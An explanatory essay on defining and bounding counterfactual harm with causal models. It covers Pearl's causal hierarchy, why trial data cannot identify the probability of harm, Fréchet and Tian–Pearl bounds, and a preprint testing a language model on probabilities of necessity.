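# Identifying counterfactual harm from learned or simulated world models

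## What is counterfactual harm, and what is a world model asked to say about it?

Counterfactual harm is how much worse off an action leaves a person than another action would have left them in the same circumstances. The idea comes from moral philosophy and law, and it now matters in computer science too because machine-learning systems help make decisions in medicine, finance and criminal justice. Such a system may rely on a world model, a learned or hand-built model that predicts what follows from each action. Predicting an action's consequences is a different task from determining whether it did harm.

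In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die, so 20% of all patients die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Because the death rates are equal, a hospital that looks only at them has no reason to prefer either treatment.

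Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey, but their reason is plausible. The same number of people die after either treatment, but those who die after treatment 1 die of the disease and would have died without treatment too, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered if left alone.

### From the philosophers' definition to a formula

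Philosophers call the underlying idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) says that an event is harmful for someone when she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses five serious objections to the account. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a new criticism by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who still describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, offers a rival definition that uses a default level of utility.

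Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a quantity that one can compute. Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action against which harm is measured, x for the context (say, the patient's medical history) and y for the outcome that occurred. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y\* P(Y_ā = y\* ∣ a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Y_ā is the outcome the same patient would have had under the default action, and y\* ranges over its possible values. The probability in front is the chance of each value, given everything known about what did happen. The utility U measures how good a result is for the patient, regardless of what the doctor or machine is aiming for. Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the cases in which the default would have left her better off. A separate formula for benefit, with the subtraction reversed, covers the cases in which she gained.

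For a patient who cares only about survival, the formula simplifies. Let Y = 1 mean death and Y = 0 survival (Richens and colleagues use the opposite coding). The harm is zero if she survives, and if she dies it is the probability that she would have lived under the default.

Before anyone acts, the outcome is still unknown, so one averages the harm over the outcomes the action might produce. In the survival case, and provided no hidden factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the average comes to

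H = P(Y_a = 1, Y_ā = 0),

the probability that a patient dies under the action and would have lived under the default. With no treatment as the default, Richens and colleagues find H = 0 for treatment 1 and H = 0.1 for treatment 2.

They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. In their model of the two drugs, out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. A comparison of death rates can show only the net gain, which is 30 lives for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected survival will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

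Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility, so that the agent gives harm more weight than benefit. They tested this on a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. However, the 90% figure depends on an assumption about how an individual patient's random variation carries over from one dose to another, and the average effects in the trials do not establish that assumption.

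### Why someone has to choose the default

The phrase "had nobody performed the action" does not specify what would have happened instead. A doctor who withholds treatment 2 might prescribe treatment 1, a placebo or nothing, and the harm of treatment 2 depends on which of these it is compared with.

When a patient dies untreated, the harm attributed to the person who failed to treat them depends on which default action is used as the baseline. If that person was a passing bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment. That is also what happened, so the harm is zero, and the bystander only failed to benefit the patient. If the person was a doctor whose clinical guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. The patient would then have had a 60% chance of living, so the harm is 0.6, even though the omission and the death are the same in both cases.

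The default action is a baseline for comparison, not necessarily the morally correct action. If the guidelines prescribe treatment 2 and treatment 2 is also the default, a fatal allergic reaction to it counts as no harm, because any action is harmless compared with itself. Richens and colleagues think that giving no treatment is the better baseline in that case, since the question is what the drug did to the patient. They offer no general method for choosing a default and leave the choice to whoever asks the question. I think this is a real but manageable drawback of the definition, because a claim that an action is harmless has no definite content until it specifies the default.

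### The model behind the numbers

The figures 0 and 0.1 come from a structural causal model. Such a model consists of a set of deterministic functions, which give each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over exogenous noise, which is everything unobserved that affects an outcome. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the functions determine what happens under every action.

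For the two treatments, Richens and colleagues use three hidden traits, each independent of the others:

- Half of the patients are robust, and recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

An untreated patient lives if she is robust. With treatment 1, she lives if she is robust or not resistant, so she dies only if she is both fragile and resistant, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Fragile patients would also have died untreated, so H = 0 for treatment 1. With treatment 2, she lives if she is not allergic. Treatment 2 therefore harms patients who are both allergic and robust, since they would have lived untreated, and this has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

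Causal modellers represent an action with the do-operator. Normally some function sets the treatment, such as a doctor's choice based on the symptoms. The operation do(treatment 2) replaces that function with the constant "treatment 2" and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. The resulting distribution of outcomes of an action a, P(Y ∣ do(a)), is the interventional distribution.

A counterfactual takes more work to compute, because it uses information about what happened to work out what would have happened under a different action. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to replaying a game of chance, where one needs to know whether the replay uses the same die roll. The computation has three steps. Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died.

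1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction). She must have been allergic. Her death carries no information about whether she was robust, so that stays at 50%.
2. Change the action. Replace treatment 2 with no treatment and keep her traits as inferred.
3. Recompute the outcome (prediction). Untreated, she lives if she is robust, so the chance that she would have lived is 0.5.

The same steps give a firmer answer for a patient who died after treatment 1. She must have been fragile and resistant, so she would certainly have died without treatment.

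The validity of a counterfactual depends on the inference about the noise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that without a calibrated estimate of the hidden factors, a learned model's supposed counterfactual is only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

### Three layers of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), sorts causal questions into three layers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), names the scheme after him and describes the layers as seeing, doing and imagining. Questions at all three layers can arise about a single patient.

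| Layer | Expression | Question about the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | P(Y = 1 ∣ treatment 2) | Her chart shows treatment 2. How likely is it that she died? |
| Intervention | P(Y = 1 ∣ do(treatment 2)) | If her doctor gives her treatment 2, how likely is she to die? |
| Counterfactual | P(Y_ā = 0 ∣ treatment 2, Y = 1) | She took treatment 2 and died. Would she have lived without it? |

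An association can differ from the effect of an intervention. If doctors reserve treatment 2 for people who are already very ill, the charts will show more deaths among those who received it than the treatment causes. A randomised trial removes that distortion and answers the interventional question. It can't answer the counterfactual question because, as Pearl observes, nobody can take the subjects who received a drug and run the experiment on them again without it.

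Each layer contains the ones below it. A model that is enough to answer counterfactual questions is also enough to answer questions about interventions and associations, and a model that is enough for interventions is also enough for associations, but a model of a lower layer is not enough to answer the questions of a higher one.

A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so that every model that fits them gives it the same value. Pearl describes an inference engine that takes in assumptions, data and a query. The engine either finds a formula for computing the answer from the data or reports that the query is non-identifiable and stops. Data from more patients make the estimate of an identifiable quantity more precise, but they can't determine a non-identifiable one, because two models can produce identical data and still give it different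 values.

In the example, a randomised trial can identify the death rates, which are 50% untreated and 20% under each drug. The harm figures also depend on the story's assumption that treatment 1 "does nothing" for the patients it fails to cure, and on the model's assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. A table of trial results contains neither assumption, and other assumptions would give different values of H with the same death rates.

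### What this asks of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of AI safety approaches with three components. The world model describes the dynamics of the AI system's environment, including the system's future effects that bear on safety. The safety specification states a property the system should have. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. For a system that prescribes drugs, a specification might be "no more than 25% of patients die". In Richens and colleagues' example, both treatments pass, and a model that predicts death rates is enough to check this. Another specification might be "no more than 5% of patients die who would have lived untreated". Treatment 1 passes and treatment 2 fails, but a verifier that has only the death rates cannot distinguish them.

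*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) links the world model to the causal one with a single equation, in which the next state is a function of the current state, the action and an unobserved disturbance. This disturbance is the causal model's exogenous noise. The paper's running example is a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Before the boat sets off, no model can predict which current it will meet, so the best available forecast averages over the possible currents. Where the boat ends up gives some information about the current it met. The counterfactual question is where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current. A standard world model answers it by averaging over the possible currents again, which ignores the information from the outcome.

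Harm can be assessed before or after an action. Someone deciding whether to approve treatment 2 wants to know the expected harm, which is H = 0.1. This is already a counterfactual quantity, even though it is a forecast, because it depends on how one patient's outcomes under two actions are related. Someone investigating a particular case afterward wants to know whether the treatment harmed that patient. The harm is zero if she survived treatment 2 and 0.5 if she died.

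That last figure would matter in court. Pearl describes the civil standard as requiring that it be more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. A claim over treatment 2 would just fail, because the probability is exactly 0.5. A claim over treatment 1 would have no chance, but a court that saw only the death rates would have to treat the two claims alike.

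## Why can a perfect simulator of actions fail to say whether an action did harm?

Suppose a hospital has a perfect simulator of a drug. In both the simulator and reality, the risk of death is r_a = 0.2 with the drug and r_ā = 0.5 without it. These two risks do not determine H, the probability of harm, because populations with different values of H can have the same r_a and r_ā.

### Three populations with the same death rates

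With two actions and two outcomes, patients fall into four groups, which causal modellers call response types. Some live whether or not they take the drug, and some die either way. The drug saves those who would die without it and live with it, and harms those who would live without it and die with it. H is the share of patients whom the drug harms.

| Response type | With the drug | Without it | Nobody harmed | 10% harmed | 20% harmed |
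| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always live | lives | lives | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Saved | lives | dies | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Harmed | dies | lives | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Doomed | dies | dies | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Risk with the drug, r_a** | | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Risk without it, r_ā** | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The harmed and the doomed die if they take the drug, and the saved and the doomed die if they don't. Total deaths in each case are the same across all three populations.

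The two treatments in the earlier example correspond to the first two populations. If the allergy to treatment 2 affected only robust patients, instead of being independent of robustness, the treatment would still have a 20% death rate but would harm 20% of all patients, as in the third population.

The death rates don't change if we replace one patient who always lives and one who is doomed with one whom the drug saves and one whom it harms. In either pair, one patient dies if both get the drug, and one dies if neither does. Making this exchange for one pair in every ten patients turns the first population into the second, and repeating it gives the third. The four unknown shares have to satisfy only three equations, because they must add up to 1 and match the two death rates, so one share is free to vary.

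A larger trial doesn't help, because it still records each patient's outcome under only one action. The probability of any set of results depends only on r_a and r_ā, so it is the same for all three populations. With a million patients in each arm, researchers should expect about 200,000 deaths with the drug and 500,000 without it, whichever population they sampled. Someone who thought the three populations equally likely before the trial should still think so after it.

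The difference is even larger for an individual case. If a patient took the drug and died, the chance that she would have lived without it is H divided by r_a, which is 0 in the first population, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The same trial results are therefore compatible both with the drug certainly having killed her and with it certainly not having done so.

The simulator lacks a coupling, which is a joint distribution of the outcomes under two actions that agrees with the known distribution of each. The coupling specifies how outcomes under one action pair with outcomes under the other. The populations in the table have the same two death rates but different couplings.

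Couplings can differ much more than these three do. Ibeling and Icard (2021) construct two models in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* in which an outcome has a 50% chance under either action. In the first, the action never changes the outcome. In the second, it causes the outcome in a share ε of cases and prevents it in an equal share, where ε can be any number between 0 and one half. If the outcome is death and ε is close to one half, a pill that kills almost half of patients and saves almost half could produce the same trial results as an inert pill.

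### Why data, capacity and likelihood do not help

*Counterfactual World Models* contains an example in which the outcome is a number instead of life or death. Let U be a hidden quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the action, the outcome is Y_a = U. Under the default, there are two possible mechanisms:

- Y_ā = U, or
- Y_ā = 1 − U.

With either mechanism, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both actions, so a perfect forecaster makes the same predictions for both mechanisms. But if the observed outcome under the action is 0.9, the default would have given 0.9 by the first mechanism and 0.1 by the second.

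If the number measures illness severity, the action never affects anyone under the first mechanism. Under the second, it makes half of all patients worse off and the other half better off. The average harm across all patients under the second mechanism is 0.25 on the severity scale, although the action's average effect is zero under both.

More data, more model capacity or a better likelihood would not settle whether the action did harm in this example. The distributions of outcomes under each action are simple and already known exactly. The likelihood measures how probable a model makes the recorded outcomes, and each record contains the outcome of only one action. The two mechanisms assign the same probability to every possible record, so training on the likelihood cannot distinguish them. A generative model that infers a noise value from what happened and reuses it under another action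 gives a definite answer, but relabeling the noise separately for each action can change that answer without changing any of the predictions that training checks.

*Counterfactual World Models* uses a minimax result to show that the competing answers can be far enough apart to matter. The minimax risk is the smallest error any method can guarantee under the least favourable mechanism consistent with what it knows. The paper proves that this risk stays above a fixed positive amount, even for a method that knows the exact distribution of outcomes under every action. This holds both for predicting what another action would have done in a particular case and for estimating the difference between the two outcomes.

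In the example with U, someone who has to guess Y_ā without knowing the mechanism gets the best worst-case guarantee by answering 0.5 whatever outcome they observed. Their mean squared error is 1/12, the same as if they had not observed the outcome. But someone who assumed that the action affects nobody would be exactly right under the first mechanism, though they could not learn from these data that they were right.

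### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved, in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that these examples are typical of structural causal models with no causal cycles and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem formally. Number the layers of the hierarchy 1 for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactuals, and let L_i(M) be everything that a model M implies at layer i. For i < j, layer j *collapses* to layer i relative to a model M\* if every model M with L_i(M) = L_i(M\*) also has L_j(M) = L_j(M\*). In other words, once you know everything about M\* at the lower layer, the higher layer has no freedom left. The theorem is then:

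> The set of structural causal models for which layer j collapses to layer i has Lebesgue measure zero, under a suitable encoding that counts models as one if they agree on every counterfactual.

Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A set can contain infinitely many points and still have measure zero. For example, a line in a square has no area.

The shares of the four response types add up to 1, so each population corresponds to a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are populations with only one type of patient. The exchange described above is possible in one direction if the population contains both patients who always live and patients who are doomed, and in the other direction if it contains both saved and harmed patients. The death rates determine H only when neither exchange is possible. Such populations contain at most two types and make up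 four of the tetrahedron's six edges, which have no volume. At every other point, H can change while the death rates stay the same.

"Almost always" in this theorem refers to volume in a space of models. It does not give the probability that a particular drug or machine is an exception, since real mechanisms are not drawn at random from that space. Ibeling and Icard, who proved the theorem with two others, note that some critics object that such arguments in statistics depend on a chosen measure.

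In 2021, Ibeling and Icard proved a version that uses a topology instead, which is a formal account of which probability distributions are close to each other. They use the weak topology, in which, roughly, two systems are close if the probabilities of their experimental results are close. They show that the interventional distributions from which all counterfactual facts are identifiable form a meager set, meaning a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set.

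This version matters in practice because the weak topology also determines which hypotheses experiments can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable, in their sense, if there is a series of tests that accept it with a probability approaching 1 as the data grow when it is true, and with no more than some fixed probability when it is false. They prove that such tests exist exactly when the hypothesis corresponds to an open set. A meager set contains no open region, so no experiment can verify that the world lies inside it, even if researchers can sample from every conceivable experiment at every step and know the time order of all the variables.

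In the drug example, the death rates would determine H if, for instance, r_a were exactly 0. But a million treated patients without a single death would be compatible with both a risk of 0 and a risk of one in ten million. Ibeling and Icard conclude that experimental data cannot verify any hypothesis strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences from that data.

### Where the known risks do settle the question

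Both theorems allow some counterfactual questions to have determinate answers. Ibeling and Icard show that the interventional layer never collapses to the associational one without assumptions, but that the counterfactual layer sometimes collapses to the interventional one. Their simplest example is a fully deterministic model, in which each action has only one possible outcome, so there is only one way to pair outcomes across actions. If a patient is certain to die with the drug and certain to live without it, the drug would harm that patient.

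Collapse is also a demanding condition, because it requires the lower layer to determine *every* counterfactual quantity. When it fails, at least one quantity is undetermined, but others may still be determined. H is determined if the risk of death, either with or without the drug, is 0 or 1. If nobody dies with the drug, or everybody dies without it, no patient can be of the harmed type, so H = 0. If nobody dies without the drug, every death with it is a case of harm, so H = r_a. If everybody dies with the drug, H is the share who would have lived without it, 1 − r_ā.

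Risks near these extremes also narrow the possible range of harm. If one treated patient in a thousand dies, the drug can't harm more than one in a thousand, whatever the coupling. The difficulty is greatest when the risk is substantial both with and without the action, as in the example.

For harm, we can drop the word "almost". Ibeling and Icard give a pair of strict inequalities under which experiments never determine H, which they call the probability of necessity and sufficiency. When researchers assign the treatment at random, the inequalities hold exactly when both risks are strictly between 0 and 1. Most medical treatments for serious diseases presumably meet this condition, so the gap affects them regardless of any argument about the volume of a space of models.

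Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities but not others, according to Yang and Bareinboim's account of the third, counterfactual layer of the causal hierarchy in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025). Researchers can, at least in principle, sample how people who would naturally follow one diet would fare on another, using a procedure called counterfactual randomisation. But Yang and Bareinboim state that no randomised experiment can yield the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The expected harm of an action is also a quantity that experiments cannot measure.

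The theorems cover only what follows from data at the lower layers. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute any counterfactual directly. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, adds that knowing properties of the mechanisms can sometimes be enough. So a simulator with the right mechanisms does contain the right value of H. But checking its predictions for each action against reality can't show that the mechanisms are right, since a simulator with a different coupling would pass the same checks.

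### A test with a language model

In *WorldKernel*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Rovai asked a capable predictor, Anthropic's language model Claude, for the missing number. That number is the probability of necessity, which is the share of cases with both the treatment and the outcome that would not have had the outcome without the treatment. For the patient who died after taking the drug, it came to 0, 0.5 or 1.

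Rovai first built two models in which the outcome occurs in 50% of untreated cases and 70% of treated ones. In one model, the treatment never prevents the outcome, and the probability of necessity is 0.286. In the other, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, and the probability of necessity is 0.5. Given the full tables of observational and interventional probabilities, Claude answered 0.40 in all five trials. Rovai says this estimate follows from independence, but that seems to be a mistake, since independence gives 0.5 by the paper's own calculation. The tables are consistent with any value from 0.286 to about 0.714, so 0.40 is possible, but they give no reason to choose it over the others.

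The main test used 300 randomly generated causal models with known answers. Claude's average error was 0.23, and for 28% of the models it gave an infeasible answer, one that no causal model with the given probabilities could produce. In the pair above, for example, an answer of 0.2 would be infeasible. The treatment raises the frequency of the outcome from 50% to 70%, so it must have caused the outcome in at least 20 of every 70 treated cases where the outcome occurred, or about 0.29. A baseline that always assumed independence had an average error of 0.18 and never gave an infeasible answer.

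The 28% figure is evidence about how well one language model handles probabilities. Claude had both risks, which are enough to calculate the range of possible values, so an answer outside that range is a reasoning error. A flawless reasoner would never make that error, but it still could not identify the true value. The case for non-identifiability rests on the proofs and would stand even if Claude had scored perfectly.

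The test doesn't establish Rovai's stronger conclusion that "prediction cannot represent uncertainty over counterfactual couplings". A language model can reply with a range instead of a single number, and working out the range requires only the two risks. In the preprint, Rovai describes the language-model test as a secondary probe and acknowledges that it used a single predictor. The predictor is identified only as "Claude, headless", with no version, so one can't tell how a current model would do. The 28% figure also depends on how Rovai generated the models, because a narrow range is easier to miss than a wide one.

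Another calculation in the preprint, which does not depend on the language model, concerns a treatment that affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable. The natural direct effect is how much the treatment would change the probability of the outcome if the intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without treatment. Rovai fixed every probability that an experiment on this system could measure and found that the natural direct effect could still be anywhere from −0.381 to +0.187. Even a complete set of experiments therefore could not determine whether the direct effect was harmful or helpful. In 27% of 300 random models of this kind, the baseline that assumed independence got the direction of the effect wrong.

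## How tightly do the known effects of actions bound the probability of harm?

The risks r_a and r_ā bound the probability of harm without determining it exactly. The width of the bounds depends on the two risks and any other available data.

### Three probabilities of causation

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) studied three quantities that Pearl had defined a year earlier. Each can be used to answer a different question about harm.

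| Quantity | Definition | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | P(Y_ā = 0 ∣ a, Y = 1) | She took the drug and died. Would she have lived without it? |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | P(Y_a = 1 ∣ ā, Y = 0) | She went without the drug and lived. Would it have killed her? |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(Y_a = 1, Y_ā = 0) | How likely is it that a patient would die with the drug and live without it? |

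PN is the quantity a court needs after an injury. PS matters to someone deciding whether to expose healthy people to a risk. PNS is the probability of harm, H.

A single equation connects them:

H = P(a, Y = 1) · PN + P(ā, Y = 0) · PS.

A patient of the harmed type either takes the drug and dies or goes without it and lives. The equation adds together the number of harmed-type patients in each situation.

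### What the two risks imply

The bounds on H take only a few steps to derive. Everyone whom the action harms has the bad outcome under the action, so H ≤ r_a. Everyone whom it harms would have the good outcome under the default, so H ≤ 1 − r_ā. For the lower bound, split the people with the bad outcome under the action into those who would have it under the default too and those who would not. The first group can't be larger than r_ā, so the second, which is H, is at least r_a − r_ā. Together,

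max(0, r_a − r_ā) ≤ H ≤ min(r_a, 1 − r_ā).

Statisticians call these Fréchet bounds. They are sharp, meaning that each bound is exact for some population with the given risks, so tightening them requires more data or assumptions. For the two treatments, with r_a = 0.2 and r_ā = 0.5, H lies between 0 and 0.2.

Tian and Pearl show that the risks alone put no limits on PN or PS, because they don't indicate who takes the drug. If the choice of drug is independent of the hidden causes of death, PN equals H divided by r_a, as before, and PS equals H divided by 1 − r_ā. For the two treatments, PN can then take any value from 0 to 1. PS is between 0 and 0.4, so at least 60% of the patients who would live untreated would also live with the treatment.

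The bounds are more useful when an action raises the risk, because PN is then at least 1 − r_ā/r_a, still assuming no confounding. This formula gives the minimum of 0.286 in Rovai's pair of models, where the risks were 0.7 and 0.5. Courts have often required the risk to more than double before they assign responsibility. A doubled risk guarantees that PN is at least one half, but Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because PN can exceed one half when the risk rises by much less. The upper bound on PN is 1 whenever r_a + r_ā is 1 or less, so known risks rarely prove that an action didn't cause an injury, though they can sometimes prove that it probably did.

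These bounds do not depend on the world being deterministic. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) allow mechanisms that remain random even when the noise is fixed, and prove that the range of possible values stays the same unless one adds further assumptions.

### What people's own choices reveal

Hidden differences between patients who choose a drug and patients who avoid it distort estimates of its effect, but they help bound the probability of harm.

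Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, start with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose a survey of patients who were free to choose then finds no deaths among those who took the drug or those who avoided it. If the drug did nothing, 10% of these patients would have died whatever they chose. Since none died, the drug must save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and both groups must have chosen correctly, so H is exactly 0.1.

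Suppose instead that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived. The drug kills nobody in this case, even though it looks deadly. It saves nobody, because everyone who took it died and everyone who avoided it lived without it. The trial found no average effect, so the drug must kill as many patients as it saves, which is none. The patients who chose it must have been the 10% who would have died in any case.

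Tian and Pearl derived sharp bounds for any combination of experimental and observational data. With P(Y = 1) as the share of bad outcomes when people choose for themselves, H is at least the largest of

- 0
- r_a − r_ā
- P(Y = 1) − r_ā
- r_a − P(Y = 1)

and at most the smallest of

- r_a
- 1 − r_ā
- P(a, Y = 1) + P(ā, Y = 0)
- r_a − r_ā + P(a, Y = 0) + P(ā, Y = 1).

Tian and Pearl obtained these expressions by linear programming, but a more intuitive derivation divides people into choosers, who take the action if left free, and avoiders, who don't. The survey gives the choosers' risk with the action. Their risk without it follows by subtraction, because the trial gives the risk without the action for everybody and the survey gives it for the avoiders. The same method gives the avoiders' risk with the action. The Fréchet bounds can then be applied to each group and the results averaged, weighted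 by group size. Multiplying out the maxima and minima gives exactly the eight expressions above.

A confounded choice carries information because it is associated with hidden traits that also affect the outcome. The choice therefore splits the population into two groups with different risks.

The method assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a drug has the same effect on someone who chose it as on someone assigned to it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that both assumptions are hard to satisfy in medicine. Trials recruit by strict health criteria, and taking part in one can change what patients expect and how they respond. The data provide a partial check on these assumptions, which imply that r_a lies between P(a, Y = 1) and 1 − P(a, Y = 0). If the estimated r_a falls outside this range, either the samples are too small or one of the assumptions is false.

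### The same treatment effect, with and without harm

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an imaginary drug that lowers the risk of death from 79% to 51% in both men and women. The trial alone puts H between 0 and 0.21 for each sex. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of men and 70% of women take the drug. Among the men, 30% die whether they take it or not. Among the women, 73% of those who take it die, compared with 30% of those who avoid it. Subtraction fills in the risks that nobody observed directly:

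| Group | Share of that sex | Risk with the drug | Risk without it | Share of the group harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who choose it | 70% | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Women who choose it | 70% | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0 |

The drug would kill 70% of the men who avoid it, or 21% of all men, but no women. The trial alone can't show this difference between the sexes.

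Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has to weigh a 21% chance that it will kill him. That figure is correct for a man picked at random and given the drug, but wrong for a man who would choose to take it, because every man the drug would harm is an avoider. For men, PN is 0, meaning that the drug killed none of the men who took it and died, and PS is 1, meaning that it would have killed every man who avoided it and lived. The 21% is therefore a strong argument against giving the drug to all men, but not against letting them choose.

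The lower bound is also limited in what it can add, because it is above zero only if the action raises the average risk among choosers or among avoiders. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) connects such average effects to lower bounds on harm. Whenever combined data prove that a drug harms someone, they also identify a group for whom it is worse on average. A doctor would already have a reason to withhold the drug from that group without considering counterfactuals.

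Mueller and Pearl built the example to yield single values for H. H is determined only when one of the two risks is 0% or 100%, which is true in every row of the table. If one more of the thousand treated women in the trial had survived, the women's data would fail the consistency check. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who reject H as a basis for treatment decisions, note in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that combined data identify it only in "certain very special cases".

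A less extreme survey gives a more typical result. Watson and Beckers keep the same trial but suppose that 60% of the choosers and 53% of the avoiders die. The choosers' risk of death without the drug is then 90%, so the drug can harm at most 10% of them. The avoiders' risk with the drug is 30%, so it can harm at most 30% of them. The upper bound on H falls from 0.21 to 0.16, and the lower bound stays at 0.

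### When a survey is worth the trouble

For someone who has only a trial, Li and Pearl (2022) calculate in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* how much adding a survey would tighten the bounds on average, treating every survey result compatible with the trial as equally likely. The expected improvement is largest when the risks with and without the action are both near one half.

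In one vaccine example, 47% of vaccinated people and 52% of unvaccinated people in a trial catch a virus. The action is withholding the vaccine, and the default is vaccination. From the trial alone, the share of people harmed by going without the vaccine is between 0.05 and 0.52. The formulas used in the example predict that a survey will raise the lower bound by about 0.22 and reduce the upper bound by about 0.23. With the results of one hypothetical survey, the range narrows to between 0.33 and 0.41, well above the five-percentage-point difference in overall risk.

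Another example is a car dealer who offers a discount. In the trial, 10% of customers buy a car with the discount and 90% buy one without it. The share who would buy only with the discount is between 0 and 0.1, and on average a survey would raise the lower bound by only 0.01. For the treatments with risks of 0.2 and 0.5, the same formulas give an expected range of about 0.06 to 0.14 instead of 0 to 0.2. These results are averages over hypothetical surveys, and real choices may not be spread evenly over the possibilities.

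### Why an automated agent's records may add nothing

A survey helps only if people's choices depend on something the records omit. Suppose an AI system decides who gets the drug using only recorded inputs, such as age and test results, and perhaps a random number. Then, among patients with the same inputs, hidden traits have the same distribution in those who get the drug as in those who do not, which means that treatment is exogenous given those inputs.

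Splitting these patients by the action they received produces two groups with the same pair of risks. The Fréchet bounds are therefore the same in both groups, and averaging them changes nothing. The algebra leads to the same conclusion. If p is the share of patients who receive the drug, the two upper limits that involve survey data become

- p · r_a + (1 − p)(1 − r_ā)
- (1 − p) · r_a + p(1 − r_ā).

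Both are weighted averages of r_a and 1 − r_ā, so each is at least min(r_a, 1 − r_ā). Tian and Pearl prove that their bounds reduce to the Fréchet bounds under exogeneity.

A system with fully recorded inputs can treat millions of patients without producing any evidence about harm beyond the risks under the two actions for each kind of patient. Its records are still useful for estimating those risks, and can replace a trial if the system sometimes chooses each action for every kind of patient. A doctor's decisions may provide more information, because she may act on signs she doesn't record, such as a patient looking frail.

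### Splitting the population by recorded traits

Recorded traits can narrow the range in the same way as choices. Let z stand for the traits recorded before the action, and let r_a(z) and r_ā(z) be the risks among people who share them. The Fréchet bounds hold within each group, so H lies between

the average of max(0, r_a(z) − r_ā(z)) and the average of min(r_a(z), 1 − r_ā(z)),

with each group weighted by its size.

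Suppose the patients form two equally large groups. In the first, nobody dies with the treatment and 10% die without it. In the second, 40% die with it and 90% die without it. The overall risks are 0.2 and 0.5, as before, so someone who can't tell the groups apart can conclude only that H is at most 0.2. Someone who can tell them apart knows that the treatment harms nobody in the first group, since nobody there dies with it, and at most 10% of the second, since only 10% there would live without it. Averaging these limits shows that H is at most 0.05, which is just low enough to meet a specification that caps such deaths at 5%.

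The limit falls because every death with the treatment occurs in the second group, while nine in ten of the patients who would live untreated are in the first. Without the grouping, the worst case assumes that patients who die with the treatment are among those first-group survivors, although they are different people.

Splitting the population never widens the range, but it may not narrow it. If r_a(z) is smaller than 1 − r_ā(z) in every group, the upper bound is still the average of r_a(z), which is r_a. Age, for example, could predict death very well and still leave the upper bound unchanged. A trait lowers this bound only if r_a(z) is smaller than 1 − r_ā(z) in some groups and larger in others. A trait raises the lower bound only if the action increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others.

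*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the same quantity under the name "fraction negatively affected". It proves that the averaged bounds are sharp when the choice of action is unconfounded given the recorded traits. The bounds narrow to a single value of H only if, in almost every group where the compared policies differ, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two actions.

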